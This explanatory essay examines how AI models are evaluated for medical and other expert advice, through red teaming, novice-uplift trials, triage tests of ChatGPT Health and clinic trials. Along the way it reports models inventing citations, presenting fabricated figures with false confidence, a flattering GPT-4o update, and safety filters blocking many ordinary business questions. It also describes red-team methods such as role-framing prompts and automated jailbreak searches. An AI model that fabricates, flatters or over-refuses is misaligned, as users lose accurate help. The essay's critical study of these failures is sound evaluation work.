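Most panels judge one answer or one piece of work at a time. GDPval gives the model all the background it needs, whereas a junior accountant may spend half the day finding out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on knowledge that nobody writes down.

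Small failures add up over a longer task. The 100 cases in PhysicianBench contain 670 checkpoints, such as finding a test result, choosing a treatment and entering an order correctly, and a model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. GPT-6 Astra passed about 87% of the checkpoints but completed only 46% of the cases. A physician who looked at one step at a time would have been impressed by the model and could have missed how often it failed whole cases.

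The models did even worse at healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. Of the 22 models the *InclusionMed* project tested, the best completed about 25% of those cases, and Astra completed 16%.

The user is a professional in all these examples. For its index, the project found no suitable benchmark that mainly tests how well models help patients, although outsiders have run their own tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version for the public. Patients may leave out details that a doctor would mention, so a model often needs to ask for them. When the project sorted HealthBench Professional's criteria into eight kinds, the ten leading models had their lowest median pass rate, 66%, on those about gathering and clarifying information.

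## Red teaming by professionals

An expert panel estimates how good a model's typical answers are, while a red team looks for its worst ones. For example, a panel of pharmacists might test a model on 500 questions like the ones customers ask, but a red team of pharmacists would start with the cases that pharmacists themselves get wrong.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every ten answers about patients with weak kidneys, and never in answers about anything else. If such questions make up 1% of what people ask, one answer in a thousand is dangerous. Even an expert who reads 50 everyday answers will probably find nothing wrong. A pharmacist who reads 50 answers about patients with weak kidneys instead, and notices 90% of errors, has a 99% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer.

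The red team's failure rate would be around 10%, a hundred times the rate among everyday answers. To convert one rate into the other, the lab has to know how often people ask about weak kidneys, which can't be learned from the red team's results. OpenAI similarly warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary use.

### From choosing specialists to fixing the model

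OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, when it released the image generator DALL-E 2. Its work with them on GPT-4 in 2023 became an early template for testing chatbots. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

The company's staff first decide which harms to look for, and therefore which professions they need, because they have seen the early test results. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI's list of possible areas also includes medicine and law, with suggested questions such as whether a new model is more overconfident or invents more citations. The specialists can then add concerns the staff hadn't thought of.

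OpenAI also has to choose which version of the model to give the specialists. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but customers will never use it. The finished product is more realistic, but if the specialists see it only after release, users may find its failures first. The briefing can be open-ended or describe a particular scenario, such as a user who wants help with fraud.

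Red teamers record the exact prompt and answer, the type of failure, its severity (e.g. low, medium or high) and their reasons for that rating. The reasons help an engineer who knows no pharmacy understand why a dose is dangerous.

OpenAI then decides whether the answer breaks an existing policy, requires a new one, or is acceptable. It can also turn findings into automated tests. Red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversations, so OpenAI added safeguards and a test for this. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the red teamers' prompts.

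By 2026, computers were doing much more of the search for weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used experts and outside testers, and also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The company reproduces each reported jailbreak, works on a fix and tests again. Some outside specialists now publish their own findings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the biosecurity organisation's scientists questioned a version of the model without its usual guardrails.

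Automated search works well when software can detect the failure, such as a model giving instructions it should have refused to give. It is less suited to finding plausible medical errors, because the software that marks the answers may also miss them.

### Clinicians test ChatGPT

Red teaming by a company is often confidential, so the most detailed accounts come from outsiders. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by 80 people, in teams that each included at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. They wrote difficult but realistic requests, such as to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a treatment, and avoided artificial commands such as telling the model to be racist.

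The researchers put 376 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later to GPT-4o, and collected 1,504 answers in all. Two medical students reviewed each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 answers (20.1%) inappropriate, a broad category that included inaccuracy, unwarranted vagueness, breaches of privacy and stereotypes. They flagged 71 answers (about 5%) as possibly dangerous to patients.

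The 20.1% applies to prompts that people wrote to expose weaknesses. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a later systematic review, mentions the red teaming but describes the figure as the share of "large language model responses in medical contexts" with inappropriate content. A reader could easily conclude that a doctor who uses ChatGPT gets a bad answer one time in five.

The figure also shouldn't be treated as an upper limit. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had physicians judge four chatbots on 222 questions from patients. They found problems in 31.5% of GPT-4o's answers, whereas Chang and colleagues' reviewers found 20.4% of its answers inappropriate. Because the reviewers and standards differed, this doesn't show that patients' questions are harder than a red team's, and the two percentages mean little without the questions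 and standards behind them.

Comparing versions on the same prompts is more informative. GPT-3.5 gave appropriate answers to 81 prompts on which at least one newer version failed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, a hospital that had checked the old version would have good reason to check the new one.

Even a simple count of failures can mislead. At a conference workshop in August 2024, 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, spent about two hours looking for harmful answers from four models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found 32 prompts that produced such answers. Eighteen of these involved GPT-4o and only five involved Llama 3 70B, which makes GPT-4o look much worse.

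But the participants preferred ChatGPT and used it more. When the organisers later ran every prompt on every model, many of GPT-4o's failures also appeared in the other models, while far fewer of the others' failures appeared in GPT-4o. Some failures didn't recur even in the model that had first produced them. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common harmful answers are, because they didn't collect the good ones.

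To estimate how often users encounter a failure, researchers need a sample of real use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system built for mental health support using both published tests and real conversations. On the published tests, which covered suicide and self-harm, the system produced harmful content in 0.4% to 11.3% of cases, compared with 29% to 54% for general-purpose models. The team then audited 20,000 real conversations with the system. Clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which it failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm (0.015% of conversations) where it did not intervene.

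The second figure is so much lower partly because most conversations presumably never mention self-harm. For a user who does mention it, the risk of a bad response is higher than 0.015%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind the system, so an independent audit would be more convincing.

### Failures that a lay tester would miss

People without medical training could spot some of the errors that Chang and colleagues collected. For example, GPT-3.5 calculated that a patient whose last period began on 1 September would give birth on 30 November, only three months later.

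A question about a heart attack was much harder to judge. Doctors call one type a STEMI, after ST elevation, a pattern on the patient's heart trace. Someone asked GPT-4 whether a woman with chest pain but no ST elevation could be having a STEMI, and it said no. A clinical reviewer pointed out that the pattern can take hours to appear, so an early trace without it doesn't rule out a STEMI. A lay tester who looked up the term would probably have agreed with GPT-4, since the pattern is part of the definition.

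Looking up references can also give false reassurance. GPT-4 cited three papers for its advice on a patient's hip and shoulder pain. All three were real and listed with the correct journals, but none supported the advice, and one compared treatments for depression. An engineer who knows that models invent citations might check that the papers exist, find all three and trust the answer more.

The teams could find other failures only by comparing answers. When they changed only details such as the patient's race, the advice on counselling stressed empathy for White patients and legal documentation for Black patients. Finding such differences depends more on systematic comparison than on medical training, so lab staff could do it themselves if they thought to.

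In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, a team told GPT-4o that it was a joint replacement surgeon, then described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement. The clinicians thought that she probably had sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't treat. A lay tester would probably not have suspected a mistake, because a knee replacement sounds like a reasonable recommendation from a joint surgeon for severe knee pain.

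In finance, an answer can be accurate and still break the rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used data from four red-teaming events with participants from finance, AI engineering and security. Trained annotators judged 772 of 7,340 answers unsafe. A model might recommend a bond, give sensible reasons and add a disclaimer. One general safety standard allows specialised advice with a disclaimer, but the rules for a broker or investment firm may not.

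The researchers also tested four general-purpose filters, programs meant to catch unsafe requests and answers. With their default settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the red teams' unsafe requests. Adding the financial categories to the instructions raised the best result to 35%, but that filter also blocked a third of 649 ordinary business questions. A lab that relied on its usual filters would therefore miss most of what these red teams found.

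Legal writing can mislead in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how an examining committee, acting as an expert panel and not a red team, graded AI answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet the committee thought the models did exceptionally well on style and language. A lay reader can judge only the style and language, and the study warns of a "false sense of legal correctness".

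In mental health, user satisfaction can also be misleading. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated patients. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters, received high ratings from these patients but also had many adverse outcomes. One clinician recognised this from early in their own career, when clients had liked them but hadn't got better. The outcomes were simulated too, so they don't show how many real people Character.AI harms. But an employee who tried it for an afternoon would notice its warmth without finding out how patients fared afterwards.

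### Specialists' opinions and trials with novices

AI companies also ask biologists and chemists whether a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon. These specialists can tell whether its answers are right, but they find it harder to judge how much a beginner would gain from those answers, because they can't easily set aside what they know.

Anthropic describes a large red-teaming exercise in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Specialists inside and outside the company, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, found that the model made expert research faster and broader. Two biologists rated it at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist.

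The red teamers also found serious weaknesses. The model invented citations, made overly optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out a request despite noticing a scientific flaw in it. Chemists reported that it stated figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The only way to tell the difference was to work out the figures again, which a beginner couldn't do.

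In the chemistry exercises, the model also seemed most capable when used by people who already knew the most. A specialist asks a precise question and discards the bad parts of the answer. A specialist's report that the model was a great help may therefore be accurate for the specialist but overstate the model's value to a beginner.

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI models help beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted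 how many people would complete the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to complete all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 69% | 55% |

If the prediction had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, but only four did, compared with five of the 76 people without AI. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about beginners in general. They were less clearly wrong about AI doubling the success rate, because with so few successes the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

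Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

AI helped beginners far more on a computer than in the laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have. Written problems require only the right answer, but laboratory work also requires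 someone to carry out the steps and notice when something has gone wrong.

Specialists who judge a model by reading its plans may therefore misjudge what a beginner could do with them, even if they assess the plans correctly. But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the result can't show that current models give beginners little help.

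In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and listed only one, Anthropic, as having run a controlled trial of how much its models helped people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial tested planning but not laboratory work.

Anthropic's 2026 exercises were also small. In one, six biologists each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a strategy to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but a random ordering of the six teams would produce the same result one time in five. All six teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure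 how they would have done without it.

Anthropic gave such results less weight in its decision because AI often does worse in real work than in short, well-defined tests, and because the company hadn't tested the model's designs in a laboratory. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Although nobody could say exactly how much help the model gave, the specialists' work still affected the release, and Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that pass advanced biology requests to a less capable model.

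### Time, money and secrecy

A red team tests only what its members know about and have time to try. Balazadeh and colleagues had 18 clinicians for about two hours, and many specialties weren't represented. If nobody on the team treats kidney disease, the team may never ask the questions the model gets wrong. A short session that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

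Outside specialists aren't fully independent of a developer that pays them, chooses them and decides which version they see. Ahmad and colleagues mention another incentive, that early access to a model can give red teamers an advantage in their own research or business. Even a specialist who reports every failure may soften a serious objection in the hope of being invited back.

Good trial design can limit funders' influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it harder to replace a disappointing result with a more convenient one afterwards.

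Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in most fields, because publishing a successful prompt could help someone misuse a model. Keeping a model's wrong answer about a heart trace secret is harder to justify. Chang and colleagues point out that companies don't have to release what their red teams find, and made their own prompts and reviews public. That allowed them to test GPT-4o, which came out after the event. But developers can train a model on public prompts, so a good score may eventually show only that the model has learned those cases.

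Finally, a developer can receive a clear warning and do nothing about it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and companies may disagree about what is acceptable, and at OpenAI the company decides. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its own testers' unease, and a company can overrule a cardiologist in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues call for thresholds set by outsiders and for ways to hold companies accountable for the risks red teams discover.

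## Health advice tested four ways

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week. Most of them can't check the answers, and neither can most of the people who build the model. The evidence about this advice is unusually varied and includes an executive's story, a test by independent doctors, a repeat of that test on other models, and trials with likely users. The results conflict, mostly because they come from measuring different things.

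### An antibiotic in hospital

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, introduced it to journalists with a personal story. The year before, she had gone into hospital with a kidney stone and developed an infection. A resident (a doctor still in training) prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against her medical history in ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could reactivate a life-threatening infection from years earlier. The resident, relieved that Simo had spoken up, explained that she had only a few minutes for each patient.

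Simo was a real patient, so this was a staff trial by an intended user, and a doctor took the warning seriously. If the warning was correct, her case shows that ChatGPT can connect a prescription with an old illness that a busy doctor has missed, but not how often it does so. If only one in a million of its weekly health users had a similar experience, OpenAI could collect 230 such stories a week, even if harmful advice were ten times as common.

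We also can't learn how often ChatGPT raises false alarms from Simo's story. Suppose one hospital prescription in 200 conflicts with the patient's history, and ChatGPT flags 90% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. Only about one warning in 23 would be right. That might be acceptable in a hospital, where a doctor can check. Someone at home deciding whether a symptom can wait until Monday may have nobody to ask, and we can learn little about that decision from Simo's experience. Even so, the experiments on stories and statistics suggest that people may remember her story for longer than any error rate.

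OpenAI also cited a review in which more than 260 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times in two years, or about three times a day each. They helped shape how urgently the model tells people to see a clinician, and OpenAI evaluated the model with HealthBench. The physicians' review involved far more expert attention than any spot check, but the 600,000 figure measures only effort. OpenAI didn't report in its post how often the physicians found an answer harmful or how often the finished product was wrong.

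### Sixty written cases

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product on triage, the decision a person at home faces about how soon they need care and where. The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only the symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results.

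They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once between 9 and 11 January, giving 960 responses.

For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently set the reference answers from published guidelines, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. Half the vignettes had a single right answer. On these, ChatGPT Health did best with moderately urgent cases and worst at the extremes. When staying at home was enough, it recommended more care in 65% of responses, but never the emergency department. In 52%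 of responses to emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which came from just four vignettes about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Information given | Sent to less urgent care |
| --- | --- | --- |
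| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. If we add the four textbook emergencies, the error rate falls to 33 of 192, or 17%. This isn't the true rate for emergencies either, because the researchers chose them to find out where the errors stopped. The 16 variants of each vignette are also nearly the same question, so the 64 responses are much better evidence about two illnesses than about emergencies in general.

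The pattern of errors is more useful than the percentage. In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health identified that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, explains in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the model got textbook emergencies right but did less well when the answer depended on how quickly a patient might get worse.

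An employee who wanted to check the emergency advice would probably ask about a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, see the right answer and be reassured. Few people without medical training would think to ask about an asthma attack in someone who can still talk, or know what the carbon dioxide reading meant.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found another fault that a spot check could easily miss. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, though the results had no bearing on the danger. A tester who tried only the version without test results would have reported that the safeguard worked. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

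### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the 52% came from the way Ramaswamy and colleagues had posed the question. The earlier team had told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, which are instructions people don't normally give a chatbot.

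Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats. Each format used either the original wording or a version that sounded more like a patient, and asked for either a single letter or an ordinary written answer. A physician had checked that the rewritten versions contained the same facts. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

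| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as less urgent than an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Ordinary prose | 50% |

The same six models, given the same medical facts, failed from 17% to 50% of the time, depending on how they were tested. Much of the difference came from scoring. When asked in prose about possible ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two AI judges then had to reduce this conditional advice to a single letter.

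The scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions, so they put "get seen today" in the 24-to-48-hour category. Every prose answer counted as a miss gave same-day advice of this kind. That advice may be too slow for some patients, but it is much safer than telling them to wait two days.

This can't explain the original result, though, because ChatGPT Health chose its own letter and no judge had to interpret its prose. An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is more relevant to that result. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. The two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in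 both formats. So forcing a model to choose a letter can make it look worse, although in the later experiment it made the models look better.

We don't know which way it affected ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't retest that product, which wasn't available in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies in the variant they used, so the closest comparison with their own results is a miss rate of 25%. That figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because the variant they used was the only one of 16 in which it got the symptoms-only asthma case right.

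Doctors may also disagree about the right answer. A physician who reviewed some of the models' answers for the replication disagreed that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department immediately. If care within 24 to 48 hours counts as acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's errors fall from 33 of 64 (52%) to 5 of 64 (8%). One physician's opinion is a weak reason to overrule three who agreed, although those three also co-wrote the original study. Still, the 52% figure depends so heavily on one reference answer that it shouldn't be quoted as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses.

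### Newer models and OpenAI's objection

The January test used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI has since changed its models. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its most advanced models on its own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues avoided some of the problems with the earlier format. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and let them answer in prose. Respiratory physicians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, graded the answers on a five-level scale that allowed for same-day care.

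Fifty of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 8% of these, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The 8% represents only four errors in 50 questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's true error rate on questions like these could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found a similar strength in another specialty. Six models chose the right level of care in 89% of responses to 50 written cases, and they generally recognised the emergencies. They more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

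These tests used different questions, and Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT Health, so we can't treat the difference between 52% and 8% as progress. But the results make it unlikely that the leading chatbots now miss half of all emergencies. A rate of four errors in 50 would still be serious for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI had a more basic objection to the January test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. It also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product's safety before a wider release.

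The replication gives this objection some support. When the models could answer freely, they asked the patient at least one question in 37% of their responses, and in 60% they made the advice depend on something the patient would have to check or report. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had forbidden such questions, argue that their test was probably generous because real patients would leave out details that the vignettes included. A conversation could therefore make the advice better or worse, and finding out would require a test with real people.

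### Members of the public with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. They gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms, decided what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

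When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did just as well at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people who used the models.

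The conversations help explain why. The table follows the share of cases in which a relevant condition came up.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
| --- | --- |
| Model reads the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because people didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. More of the loss occurred when the model named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

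Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who saw only one of these conversations would have formed a strong and misleading impression of the model.

A lab employee pretending to be a patient would probably score closer to the model's 95% than to the public's 34%, because someone who works with chatbots knows to give them details. The employee could judge the model accurately and still be wrong about how much it will help the public.

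Substitutes for real people didn't work well either. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations with scripted patient replies. That would show whether a model asks the right questions, but not which details a frightened person would forget.

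The trial has two limits. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might try harder or might panic. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now very old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details and giving one clear recommendation. OpenAI raised the models' age in its reply to OPB and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. We can't infer from the trial how people would do with ChatGPT today, but it shows that a model's own score can be a very poor guide to how its users will do.

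*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* compares the Oxford trial with the ChatGPT Health test and concludes that the quality of the advice depends heavily on the information the model receives. That was true overall in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where adding measurements raised accuracy from 55% to 78%. But in the four emergency vignettes, the error rate was 56% with measurements and 47% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, better information from patients might not fix every kind of error.

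### Why employees can't stand in for patients

US guidance on medical devices already addressed much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. The FDA advises against using a manufacturer's employees in the final validation test because they may be biased, but several of its other recommendations would rule out most AI lab staff anyway.

The most important requirement is that participants represent the intended users. The FDA treats health professionals and lay people as separate groups, so neither OpenAI's 260 physicians nor its engineers could represent patients.

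Participants should also have no more training than real users will get. If most buyers will receive none, the manufacturer shouldn't train the participants. An engineer who has spent two years writing prompts has had much more training than a patient. The FDA warns that even in earlier, less formal tests, participants may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful".

The FDA also wants manufacturers to watch what people do instead of relying on their opinions, because users don't always notice their mistakes. The participant who chose to lie down in a dark room might still have rated the chatbot highly. The test should include even rare situations if a mistake in them could cause serious harm.

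It's unclear whether even this non-binding guidance applies to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI describes as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, suggests that OpenAI may have chosen such language to stay outside the legal definition of a device, and notes that a manufacturer's own claims aren't enough to avoid regulation. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) reports that many products that analyse people's health data will now escape FDA review if they make no explicit medical claims.

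Before releasing the product widely, OpenAI tried it with a small group of outside users, starting in January. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) credits their feedback with shaping the version it began offering to US adults on 23 July. These were people the product was intended for, which is an advantage over a staff trial. But a person whom the model wrongly told to wait two days may never learn that the advice was wrong, and so can't report it.

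### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

The same questions arise when the user is a clinician. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means there may be a serious mistake. The clinician has to read the warning before continuing but can still ignore it.

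*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's own clinical and technical staff used the tool extensively and tried to make it fail before Penda introduced it. These staff knew both medicine and the clinics, and their dogfooding worked well in several respects. For example, they discovered that dismissing one red warning could trigger another, in a loop that would have led clinicians to ignore all of them.

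However, the testers missed a problem that appeared as soon as many clinicians used the tool at once. Responses became so slow that the advice often arrived too late to be useful. A few testers could not have produced enough traffic to reveal this, however well they knew medicine. Penda discovered it by sending people to every clinic to watch clinicians work.

Clinicians also ignored many of the warnings in the first weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. After Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20%. If the trial had ended after a month, the same model would have looked much less useful.

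Penda had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing who had used AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Of those clinicians' patients, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. All 36 clinicians with access who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and helped write the paper.

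*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

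The notes were clearly better, as they had been in the earlier study. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. Some of this may reflect better records rather than better care, because reviewers saw only what the clinician had written down. It may also be that the care improved and most patients would have recovered anyway. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

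The trial can rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. They added no incentives to follow the advice, and clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the red warnings that experts reviewed. The experts considered 92% of those warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

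A clinician's story about AI Consult resembles Simo's. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says the tool helped her recognise it and that otherwise the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Nothing in the trial contradicts her account. If the tool helped one child in 5,000 this way, that would be about one patient in the group that had it, compared with 102 in that group whose treatment failed.
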